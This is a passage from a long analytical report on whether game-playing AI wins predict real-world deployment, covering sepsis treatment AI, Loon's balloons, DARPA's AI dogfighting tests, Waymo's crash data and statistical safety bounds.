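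Even if many patients' treatment matched the AI Clinician's advice, comparing their outcomes with those of other patients could mislead. Doctors tend to give more vasopressors to sicker patients, so high doses can appear to cause deaths that the illness caused. Analysts can adjust for blood pressure and laboratory results, but not for something a doctor noticed at the bedside and never recorded. The patients whose treatment matched the advice may also have been easier to treat.

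The reward is also hard to define. A reward based only on survival is the same for a patient who recovers fully and one who leaves hospital with lasting organ damage. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, point out that useful outcomes are rare, delayed and hard to specify, and that structured records often fail to capture how a patient responded to treatment. They used doctors' written notes to learn a better objective.

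A prospective study, which follows new patients instead of analysing old records, could answer some of these objections. The registry entry for *AI Clinician XP2* (2023) describes an observational study in intensive care with 64 participants, due to start in February 2023 and finish in June. Senior doctors would evaluate the system as it ran in real time, according to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*. The entry was last updated in February 2023 and lists the study's status as unknown. The study may have been completed since then, but 64 participants, some of them doctors, would be too few to show whether the system saved lives.

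Researchers have continued to work on the problem. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* describes a later program that learned from records when to start the vasopressor vasopressin. A medical informatics conference in November 2026 included *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, a paper on auditing such treatment policies.

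Hospitals have been willing to use AI that warns of possible sepsis and leaves the choice of treatment to doctors. Scientific American reported that about 2,000 staff at five Johns Hopkins sites used one such program, TREWS, in more than 760,000 patient encounters. The results suggested earlier diagnosis and lower mortality. Doctors can check a warning more easily than a recommended dose, because they can examine the patient to find out whether sepsis is present.

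### Loon's balloons

Loon, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access. The balloons had to stay near the people they served but had no engines to push them sideways, so they steered by rising or descending to find wind blowing in a useful direction.

*Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schuler, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) traces the family of methods behind Loon's learned controller to the DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games in 2013. Programs of this kind estimate the future reward from each available action and usually take the action with the highest estimate. Loon's controller received a full reward whenever the balloon was within 50 kilometres of its target, and less as it drifted further away.

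*Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) describes training a balloon controller on tens of millions of simulated flight hours. Osprey's *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI* explains that wind measurements were sparse and forecasts often wrong, so the team added random variations to historical wind data. This prepared the controller for many plausible winds.

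In July 2019 Loon flew one balloon with the learned controller above Peru, near another that used the company's existing software. The learned controller kept its balloon closer to the target. A test over the Pacific lasted 39 days, with several balloons and nearly 3,000 flight hours. The learned controller kept balloons in range more often and used less power, even though Loon had chosen a place where the existing software worked very well. Loon then deployed the learned controller in its normal operations.

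Alphabet announced Loon's closure in January 2021, about seven weeks after Candido's article. Astro Teller, who ran Alphabet's experimental projects, wrote in *Loons Final Flight* (2021) that the road to commercial viability had proved "much longer and riskier than hoped". Loon had set out to reach people who were among the least able to pay, and SpaceNews reported that its chief executive, Alastair Westgarth, said the company had not found a way to get costs low enough for a lasting business.

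Better navigation could reduce costs, but only so far. Schuler and colleagues report that Loon's balloons were within range about 55% of the time. If each balloon's position were independent of the others, the chance that at least one of n balloons was in range would be

1 − 0.45ⁿ

Reaching 99% would take six balloons. Balloons in the same area encounter similar winds, so a real service might need more. Even if the controller beat the previous software, Loon could still need more balloons than it could afford.

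### Looking for AlphaStar's descendants

Weather forecasting was one suggested use of AlphaStar's methods. DeepMind now has weather models, called WeatherNext, which Fortune (2025) lists among the tools the company is offering British scientists. These models learn from past weather data rather than by playing against opponents, so they are not evidence that AlphaStar's method transferred.

DeepMind's best-known practical applications of its game-playing programs, including its video controller and AlphaDev, derive from AlphaZero and MuZero. AlphaStar's absence from such a short list is weak evidence that its training method has gone unused. A company could use the method in scheduling or military software without publicising it, and parts of it could be used in a product under another name.

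A supplier that says its product is based on AlphaStar should be able to identify the parts it reused. AlphaStar learned first by imitating human games, then by playing in a league of agents, some of which were trained to find weaknesses in the others. A product that handles hidden information or makes long-term plans may not use these methods, even though AlphaStar had to do the same things.

### What stopped these projects

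The causes fall into five groups: technical failure, missing data or a missing simulator, goals that nobody could measure well, institutional barriers, and economics. The table gives a judgement for each case.

| Case | Most likely main cause | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Watson at MD Anderson | Missing or inaccessible data | Difficulty reading notes, poor management, rising costs |
| Watson for Oncology | No agreed measure of the best treatment | Training from one hospital, little outcome data, weak sales |
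| National Grid talks | Unknown, possibly institutional | No direct control over most electricity use |
| AI Clinician | No safe way to test treatments by trial and error | Incomplete records, delayed outcomes, need for clinical trials |
| Loon | Economics | Dependence on suitable winds |

A game mainly tests for technical failure, and only under match conditions. Watson's score showed that it could answer quiz clues, but not how well it would handle a doctor's abbreviations. Ferrucci's comparison with a children's reading test would have been more useful to a hospital than the score.

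An account of how a game-playing program was trained can reveal a need for data or a simulator that match scores don't show. The amount of practice behind OpenAI Five was a warning to anyone planning to train robots the same way, and OpenAI later gave a shortage of data as one reason for closing its robotics team.

Game results could not have revealed the other three causes. Games have rules that decide who won, so they don't test whether people can agree on a goal. They also don't test whether a hospital will change its records system or whether customers can afford a service. A buyer has to investigate these questions separately, and can do so before paying for technical work.

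### Whether a stall is only a delay

A stalled application may still be deployed later, once the missing data exist or costs fall. After the cancer projects failed, Watson's technology recovered commercially, but in much easier tasks than choosing cancer treatments. In 2021 IBM reported 40,000 Watson customers, many of whom used it for tasks such as answering customer enquiries. Lohr also reported a comparison by the Allen Institute for AI in which Watson matched or sometimes beat rival services on standard language tasks.

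Researchers are studying balloon navigation again. Schuler and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory trained controllers for cheaper solar balloons that fly for less than a day. One of their best controllers kept its simulated balloon in range 75% of the time in April, though they had trained it only on forecasts with reasonably varied winds. Controllers trained for the south-western United States did much worse near the equator. The team had not yet flown a balloon with the new controllers.

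Whether a stalled project can work later depends on what stopped it. Language models can now read untidy text far better than Watson could in 2012, which removes one of MD Anderson's difficulties. They can't recover outcomes that nobody recorded, or make doctors agree on how to weigh a longer life against severe side effects. Loon's navigation method could become worth using again, unchanged, if balloons were cheaper or a customer had more money.

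## Safety evidence for aircraft and cars

A hospital that gives up on a program such as Watson can go back to relying on its doctors, but an error by the software controlling an aircraft or a car can kill someone within seconds. Developers therefore have to show that dangerous errors are very rare before anyone uses the software routinely, and a winning score in a game is poor evidence of that.

Work on AI air combat started from a widely publicized game result, and the US military has spent six years building on it. Driverless cars reached routine use without a famous victory over a human, and they have now covered enough miles for researchers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers.

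### The simulated dogfights of 2020

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, wants pilots to trust AI enough to let it fly the aircraft while they manage the wider battle. DARPA chose dogfighting, or close-range combat between fighter aircraft, as a test problem for its Air Combat Evolution programme. The programme began with the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between AI programs flying simulated F-16s. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), who helped to run the contest at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describe it in *AlphaDogfight Trials*.

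Eight teams entered, including a university institute, several small companies and Lockheed Martin. The laboratory gave them practice opponents ranging from an aircraft that flew straight and level to programs trained by self-play. During self-play, the laboratory's software chose strong earlier versions as opponents more often than weak ones. It also made the task slightly harder whenever the newest version was winning often enough.

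Falco, a program from a small company, Heron Systems, won the contest. Heron trained it for about five weeks against a league of 102 agents, with at least 4 billion training examples, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*. At the first trial, in November 2019, the competing programs could barely fly. In August 2020 Falco beat Lockheed Martin's program by 16 kills to 4. It then won all five fights against an F-16 instructor, call sign Banger, who had flown the aircraft for more than 2,000 hours.

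As with AlphaStar, a 5–0 score by itself only supports a win rate of at least 55%. The match conditions limit the result further. Falco had perfect information about the state of both aircraft, while a real pilot has to find the enemy by eye or with imperfect sensors. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset and did not feel the physical strain of hard turns.

Falco also didn't have to fire a gun, because an aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside a cone 3,000 feet long and one degree wide. The far end of the cone is about 52 feet across, roughly the length of an F-16, so the scoring rewarded very steady aim. Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, credited many of the program's wins to smooth control. Precise control is useful in a fighter but is only part of a pilot's job.

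In training, pilots must stay at least 500 feet apart and may not take shots from nearly head-on. The simulation left out both safety rules, and both aircraft routinely broke them. Banger said his training made him reluctant to fly where he might hit something, and that the AI would exploit this. The rules would not apply in a real war, so the match was not necessarily unfair. But an air force could not safely test a program that flew this way against a crewed aircraft.

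The pilot, Banger, had one advantage, since he could learn during the event and Falco could not. In the last fight, he took the combat down to the minimum permitted altitude, which stands in for the ground. According to Bell, Heron's agents had earlier been breaking that limit in almost half of defensive situations, and the company had focused on fixing this before the final. Falco stayed above the limit and won, but its 5–0 score did not show how recently its predecessors had been "crashing" so often.

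DeMay and colleagues were proud of the result but acknowledged that perfect information was unrealistic. They wrote that the technology still faced technical and cultural challenges before it would be ready.

### From the simulator to a real F-16

The US Air Force Test Pilot School has a heavily modified two-seat F-16, the X-62A, that experimental software can fly. In December 2022, four organisations tested their AI programs on it, including Shield AI, which had bought Heron in 2021. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) does not name Falco, the program that beat Banger, so the flights support the claim that Falco's training method could work on a real aircraft, but not a claim about Falco itself.

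The aircraft was real, but its opponents and weapons were still simulated. A safety pilot was on board to take over if necessary. Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, reported no major problems but said the results differed in some ways from those in simulation. DARPA had planned to test the programs on small drones first but skipped that stage, which saved a year or more.

The AI consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but nothing stopped it from making manoeuvres that a real F-16's airframe might not survive. Developers added structural limits before the live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

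The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, as Kohler reported in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024). Kohler, who writes for an Air Force test wing, gives 21 as the total, while Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 21 flights before the dogfights began. Over 21 flights, the average is nearly 5,000 changed lines per flight. Quick changes help researchers learn, but they also mean an early flight tested different software from a later one.

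In September 2023 the X-62A fought mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to head-on attacks, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during these fights. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that the X-62A also stayed within the norms that human pilots follow for safe flight.

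Officials refused to give the score, citing national security. Hefron said that asking who won did not capture the nuance of the testing. He had a point, since the AI had already won in simulation and the flights were testing whether it could fly safely near a person. But without the score, outsiders can't check how much of its advantage the AI kept once it had to stay within the aircraft's limits and keep its distance.

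The April 2026 tests used data from a real sensor instead of perfect information. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that AI agents used an infrared sensor to guide the X-62A through 27 intercepts over eight flights. The target was a T-38 training jet (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). An intercept means flying into position against another aircraft, which is only part of a dogfight. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of attempts.

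In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an ordinary F-16 fitted with a kit called VENOM. The kit controls the aircraft and its sensors without changing the F-16's core software, and a pilot can switch between human and AI control. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the first flight came two years after the modifications began. VENOM showed that testers could use a standard F-16 as well as the X-62A, which is a unique aircraft. Pilots still sit in the cockpit to monitor the AI.

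| Date | Test | What it added | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Falco against Banger | Wins over an expert pilot | Simulated aircraft, perfect information |
| December 2022 | X-62A against simulated opponents | Control of a full-size fighter | Simulated weapons, safety pilot |
| September 2023 | X-62A against a crewed F-16 | A real opponent flying nearby | Secret results, safety pilots |
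| April 2026 | X-62A intercepting a T-38 | Data from a real sensor | Intercepts only |
| July 2026 | VENOM F-16 | AI control of a standard F-16 | Early tests, pilot aboard |

Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes mock dogfights within visual range as routine for AI by September 2026. DARPA's next goal is combat between several aircraft beyond visual range. James Valpiani, who was managing the VENOM tests for DARPA, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform, and how far people could trust it, in the confusion of modern warfare. Test flights without a real enemy can't fully resolve those questions, because an enemy would try to deceive the sensors and exploit patterns in the AI's behavior.

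In 2024 Valpiani identified another obstacle, the lack of any way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning as fit to fly. Six years after the 5–0 result, the work has moved from level 0 to roughly level 3 on the scale by Tang and colleagues. Level 3 means confined operation in the real world.

### What a record without failures can prove

A run of flights without an accident is encouraging, but a short run can't rule out a serious risk. Suppose a system makes n attempts without a failure. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of failure, p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

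(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 attempts without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3%.

Hefron said that the pilots never had to take control from the AI on the X-62A's 21 flights before the dogfights. By the exact formula, that record is compatible with a takeover on as many as 13% of flights. Even this bound is too low, because the calculation assumes that every flight tested the same system under similar conditions, but the software kept changing and the later dogfights were more demanding.

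Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. The distance a driverless fleet would have to cover without a death, to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse, is

3.00 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) = 275 million miles

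A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance. If one person died during that time, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles, and after two deaths to 578 million.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than setting an upper limit on it. To estimate the rate to within 20%, a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected. A company can't responsibly collect that evidence before starting a service. It has to rely on other tests and on data from less serious crashes, which happen more often, and then keep checking safety after deployment.

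### Driverless cars in 2026

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars carry paying passengers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. This is deployment in the strict sense, and the distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles.

Driving 275 million miles would not by itself prove that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. That figure applies only if nobody has died, and Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries. The company says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths. Kalra and Paddock also used a national death rate that includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets.

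The evidence on injuries is much better. Waymo compares its crashes with police records from the areas where it operates, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The table shows vehicles involved in crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
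| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in the vehicle being counted | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |

Waymo's 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could be from 85% to 99%, even if the human figure is exact. Waymo also needs police reports to classify these crashes, and it marks a case as "unknown" when it can't get the report in time. Reclassifying a few crashes would noticeably change the percentage, but Waymo's rate would still be much lower.

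The benefit varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. A driverless car can avoid running a red light more easily than it can prevent the driver behind from hitting it.

Waymo has a stake in the results of these comparisons, although it bases them on crash reports required by the US government and publishes the data. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide an independent check in *Rise of the machines*, which was funded by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group. They read the descriptions of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. This mattered because driverless-car companies had to report even trivial contact, while human drivers often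 fail to report much worse crashes.

Only 22% of the 736 crashes assessed across all companies met or might have met that standard. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo had 89 of these, 64 of them with no human driver in the car. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so the driverless rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%).

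The results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, though Waymo had driven too little there for the difference to mean much. Teoh and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to new cities or other companies.

Nobody died in the driverless crashes studied, but this is weak evidence about the risk of fatal crashes. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 1.1 per 50 million miles. At that rate, a driverless fleet would have had a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes in 50 million miles.

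Some of the difference in injuries is unrelated to driving skill. Of Waymo's 64 crashes, 31 involved an empty car, so fewer people were at risk. The places and times also differed. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, although the study's data didn't show how far each group had driven on such roads.

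Teoh and colleagues also caution that crashing less often than people do doesn't make a driverless car "safe". The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and a careful driver would do better. A city deciding whether to allow a driverless service may care about total injuries, which makes the average driver a reasonable comparison. A sober, attentive driver deciding whether to ride in one of the cars has reason to compare it with a careful driver instead.

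Rare events can also end a service, whatever its average safety record. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a car from Waymo's competitor Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Each crash was enough to shut down the company's programme.

### Apple's drivers trained by self-play

Waymo's record is evidence about driverless cars, not about game-playing methods in general. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple tested those methods more directly in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). They trained a driving policy without any examples of human driving, in a simulator where it shared the road with copies of itself. The policy practised over 1.6 billion kilometres (about a billion miles). One machine with eight graphics processors could simulate 42 years of driving every hour.

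The policy then beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks, including tests based on recorded traffic with human drivers. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents, or about 3.8 million miles at 25 miles per hour.

These are strong results for self-play, because driving is not a contest with a winner and the policy had to cope with people it had never practised with. But the benchmarks were simulations too, and the policy received descriptions of the road and nearby vehicles. Like Falco, it did not have to work out what was around it from raw sensor data, such as camera images.

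The study did not test the policy on a physical car. Bloomberg had reported in February 2024 that Apple was cancelling its car project, and the company does not appear to have announced a road test of the policy since. The method therefore remains at level 0 for driving.

A billion simulated miles also can't replace Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles on the road, mainly because the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate only under the conditions of the test. If no pedestrians in the simulator step out from behind a van, extra miles in it provide no information about that danger. Simulation is still valuable for training and for finding faults, and Waymo uses it to evaluate its cars, but someone has to show separately that the simulator's results match those on the road.

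### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation has a much higher safety standard than driving. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for airliners, any system failure that could cause a catastrophe should be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually take to mean no more than about one per billion flight hours.

The figure came from accident records. Airliners had been having about one serious accident in every million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems. Regulators assumed that an airliner might have about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the risk among them:

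(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × (1 ÷ 10) × (1 ÷ 100) = 1 in 1,000,000,000

OpenAI Five, which had one of the best public records of any game program, lost 42 of its 7,257 games against the public, or one in 173. If a game takes about 45 minutes, it lost once in roughly 130 hours of play. The aviation target is nearly 8 million times as strict. This ratio shows how far a 99.4% win rate is from the kind of evidence aviation requires, but it doesn't measure how dangerous such a program would be in an aircraft, because a lost game is not a crash and OpenAI Five's opponents were trying to beat it. The target also applies to rare conditions, and KataGo's losses to weak but specialised opponents show that an excellent average can hide serious failures in such conditions.

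By the rule of three, showing through flying alone that the target is met would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophe. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years. Engineers instead analyse how each part can fail and use backups. If two computers fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion.

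This approach is harder to apply to a neural network. Engineers can examine a policy's weights, but they can't tell from them which situations will lead it to make a dangerous choice. A second copy of the policy is also a poor backup, because it would make the same mistakes.

The difference in standards helps explain why driverless cars entered service first. Human drivers in the study by Teoh and colleagues had about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which at 25 miles per hour is one fatal crash every 1.8 million hours. A driverless car can therefore be safer than human drivers while falling far short of the aviation target.

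### Monitors, fallbacks and restricted areas

Developers don't have to prove that a learned policy is reliable on its own if they can limit the harm from its mistakes. One way is to add a safety monitor, a simpler program that checks the policy's actions and hands control to a fallback when they become dangerous. Engineers can test and analyse the monitor and the fallback with established methods, without knowing how the policy chooses its actions.

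Suppose a car is travelling at 25 miles per hour, or 11.2 metres per second, towards a stationary obstacle. If the brakes slow it by 6 metres per second every second, it needs 10.4 metres to stop. A delay of a fifth of a second before the car starts to slow adds another 2.2 metres. The monitor must therefore trigger the brakes while the obstacle is still at least 12.6 metres away, whatever the policy's output. Engineers would add a margin for wet roads and errors in measuring the distance.

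The benefit can be large. If the policy makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor or fallback fails to deal with one such error in 10,000, the combined rate is

(1 ÷ 1,000) × (1 ÷ 10,000) = 1 in 10 million hours

But the monitor has to catch errors that the policy misses. Suppose that one in 100 of the policy's dangerous errors comes from a faulty sensor that also misleads the monitor. Those errors alone would cause a failure every 100,000 hours, rather than every 10 million. A buyer should ask whether the monitor has its own sensors and what happens when one of them fails.

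The F-16's automatic collision-avoidance system works similarly, with a human pilot in place of the learned policy. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground or another aircraft and the pilot doesn't react, the system takes control and steers away. It has saved several lives. The Test Pilot School is developing comparable protection for AI. In April 2026 it tested stricter safety rules on the X-62A to keep AI agents within limits set by the operator, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

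A human can also be the fallback, but only if there is time to act. At a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, the X-62A and its opponent would cover the last 2,000 feet between them in just over a second. A safety pilot who waited until they were that close to judge whether the AI was making a mistake might be too late. This is one reason for testers to start with defensive manoeuvres and keep the aircraft further apart than they would be in combat.

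The fallback has to be safe too. An aircraft has to keep flying, whereas a car can usually stop, but stopping can cause a crash or block an ambulance. Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian while trying to pull over after the collision, a manoeuvre meant to make the situation safer. Developers need to test these responses as thoroughly as normal driving.

Waymo's cars can also contact a person for information when they meet something unusual. The company says this remote assistance has helped it expand safely, and that an outside audit found the programme followed industry best practices. Waymo's crash rates therefore reflect the whole service, including its remote staff. They don't show how the driving software would perform without that help, so a competitor that copied only the software could not assume the same results.

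Restricting where a system operates reduces the number of situations it has to handle. Waymo's cars are at Level 4 on an industry scale of driving automation, so they need no human driver under specified conditions, such as certain places or weather. Their driverless trips in the IIHS study did not include motorways, and the cities in Waymo's comparison have little snow. Waymo could therefore start a service without showing that its cars could drive in a blizzard.

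Safety evidence applies only to the conditions in which it was gathered. A good record on city streets doesn't establish that a car can handle a motorway, where speeds are higher and stopping is more dangerous. Each time a company adds a city, a type of road or a new kind of weather, it needs to run new tests and monitor the cars closely for a period.

Safety protections also reduce performance. A monitor that enforced the 500-foot rule would have blocked some of the close passes Falco flew against Banger, and one that is too cautious could take over so often that the policy is of little use. A supplier that quotes a game or simulator result should say whether the safety limits were on. For a proposed deployment, it should report the system's performance with all protections on, how often the monitor intervened, and how many of those interventions were necessary.

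## Forecasting deployment from a game result

A buyer who has checked a match, compared the game with the job and read the safety evidence still has to decide when to expect a usable product, if ever. A forecaster can start from the record of how long earlier applications took and adjust for the case at hand, though there is no formula for predicting the date from a win.

### From a claim to a forecast

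Suppose that in December 2026 a supplier of robot arms tells a car maker that Ace's wins over table tennis professionals show robots are ready to sort parts on its production lines. The car maker could make its own forecast in five steps:

1. Name the application, the level of real-world success and a date. "Robots will soon be useful in factories" can never turn out wrong. "By the end of 2029, robots will sort parts in every shift on at least one car production line, as a paid service with nobody standing by" can, and it describes level 5, a commercial product.
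2. Choose comparable cases, including ones that stalled.
3. Measure the deployment lag in each case, which is the time from a headline game result to routine use of something descended from it.
4. Adjust for differences between those cases and the new one, such as how much harm a mistake would do.
5. Write down in advance which observations would raise or lower the estimate.

The car maker also has to decide which robots' success would count. Only robots trained with Ace's methods count if the question is whether those methods will reach production lines. If the company just wants its parts sorted, any robot counts, so the probability of success is higher.

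### How long earlier applications took

Each row of the table pairs a game result with an attempted or proposed application. The table omits AlphaFold, AlphaChip, the AI Clinician and Waymo's cars because they did not take their methods from a game-playing program. A plus sign marks an unfinished case, whose years are counted up to December 2026.

| Game result | Application | Routine use | Lag in years | Status |
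|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Jeopardy!*, Watson, 2011 | Treatment advice at MD Anderson | None | 15+ | Shelved in 2016 |
| *Jeopardy!*, Watson, 2011 | Watson for Oncology | By 2017 | 6 at most | Withdrawn in 2020 |
| Atari, DeepMind's program, 2013 | Steering Loon's balloons | By 2020 | 6 to 7 | Ended in 2021 |
| Go, AlphaGo, 2016 | Saving energy on Britain's grid | None known | 10+ | Talks in 2017 |
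| Go, chess and shogi, AlphaZero, 2017 | AlphaDev's sorting routines | 2023 | 5 to 6 | In use |
| StarCraft II, AlphaStar, 2019 | Factory management | None known | 7+ | Only suggested |
| Dota 2, OpenAI Five, 2019 | Robot hands | None | 7+ | Team closed in 2020 |
| Board games and Atari, MuZero, 2019 | Video compression | 2022 | 2 | In use |
| Simulated dogfights, Falco, 2020 | Fighter aircraft | None | 6+ | In testing |

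For the four applications that reached routine use, the median lag was just under six years. That understates the lag for the whole group because it leaves out the five applications that have not reached routine use. Eight of the nine have had at least seven years, and only half of those eight reached routine use in that time. The median lag for all nine is therefore about seven years at best, and it could be much longer. Two of the four that reached routine use have since ended.

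One of the nine applications, or 11%, arrived within three years. That share is the most relevant figure for the car maker, whose horizon is also three years. With so few cases, a 95% interval for the share runs from less than 1% to 48%. The cases also aren't independent, since two concern Watson and five began with DeepMind programs. The 11% is a starting estimate, and later evidence should be able to change it substantially.

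Both applications still in use are software, and their developers could test every result before anyone relied on it. Google also owned the video service that used MuZero, so DeepMind didn't have to persuade an outside customer. Of the three applications that control machines, only Loon's reached routine use, and it took at least six years. A factory robot is more like those three than like a video codec, so the car maker should start below 11% if it is asking about Ace's methods alone.

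### Why people remember the successes

A list of cases drawn from memory or suppliers' brochures will make deployment look more likely and faster than it is. Companies announce the systems they put into use, and often publish papers about them, but they may say nothing when they give up on one, as seems to have happened with the National Grid talks.

Suppose, for example, that companies try 100 applications and 20 succeed. If people later hear about 18 of the successes but only 12 of the 80 failures, they will see a success rate of 60% (18 of 30) when the true rate is 20%.

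Recent wins also make lags look shorter, because only the quickest applications have had time to finish. Of the table's four applications of results from 2019 or later, only MuZero's has finished, so the average lag for finished applications in this group is just MuZero's two years.

A better method is to start from predictions made at the time, such as Silver and Hassabis's early hopes for AlphaGo and the uses that press coverage suggested for AlphaStar. A forecaster who collects these predictions for several wins and checks what became of each will find the failures as well as the successes. This takes a few days of tedious work, which is worthwhile for a buyer with a large contract at stake.

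### How far a win should move the estimate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that new evidence justifies. Let p be the probability that deployment is near, before the evidence arrives. Let a be the chance of seeing the evidence if deployment is near, and b the chance of seeing it if deployment is not near. The new probability is

pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b)

The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Before hearing of any game result, a buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain product will be in routine use within three years. Then an AI program wins at a game that resembles the job. The buyer believes that such a win had a 90% chance of happening if deployment is near. But researchers choose games that suit their methods, so the buyer gives it a 60% chance even if deployment is far off:

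(0.10 × 0.9) ÷ (0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.6) = 14%

Now suppose that the buyer learns of a successful field trial instead. A trial in a real workplace might have a 60% chance of succeeding if deployment is near and only 10% if it is not:

(0.10 × 0.6) ÷ (0.10 × 0.6 + 0.90 × 0.1) = 40%

A successful trial raises the estimate much more than a win does, although in both situations the buyer thought a successful trial less likely than a win. The size of the increase depends on the ratio of a to b, which is 1.5 for the win and 6 for the trial. If the buyer learned of both results, and neither made the other more likely, the ratios would multiply to 9 and the probability would reach 50%.

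Even a ratio of 1.5 may be too high. Walking control for four-legged robots reached commercial products without any famous win, so the chance of a win when deployment is near may be below 90%. If that chance were also 60%, the ratio would be 1 and a win would provide no information.

A buyer could also count a win twice. Every case in the table of lags began with a headline game result, so a starting estimate of one in nine already accounts for the win, and the buyer should not also apply the 1.5. The buyer should still adjust for the field trial, which that estimate does not include.

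### What expert surveys got right and wrong

Buyers often turn to expert forecasts, some of which can now be checked against events. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017) asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would be capable of 32 specific tasks and several whole jobs. They ran the survey in May and June 2016, soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Levermore (2023) judged which of the tasks AI had publicly achieved by February 2023. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022) checked two of the game forecasts and ran a new survey in 2019.

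| Task or job | Year of even odds, 2016 survey | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2019 | Not achieved by February 2023 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | A program beat top players in July 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not achieved by February 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2022 | Grandmaster level in 2019, but not the best by February 2023 |
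| Write simple Python programs | 2024 | Achieved by February 2023 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Disputed |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Work in a shop | 2031 | Not yet due |
| Work as a surgeon | 2053 | Not yet due |

Even among games, the experts' forecasts were wrong in both directions. Poker came slightly earlier than they predicted, while Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult, fell behind schedule despite looking much easier. Zhang's team counted the Atari task as done in March 2020, when DeepMind published a program called Agent57, but three years later Levermore marked it as not done. Since careful readers can disagree about whether a program has beaten people at Atari, a forecast about "useful" factory robots needs far more exact wording.

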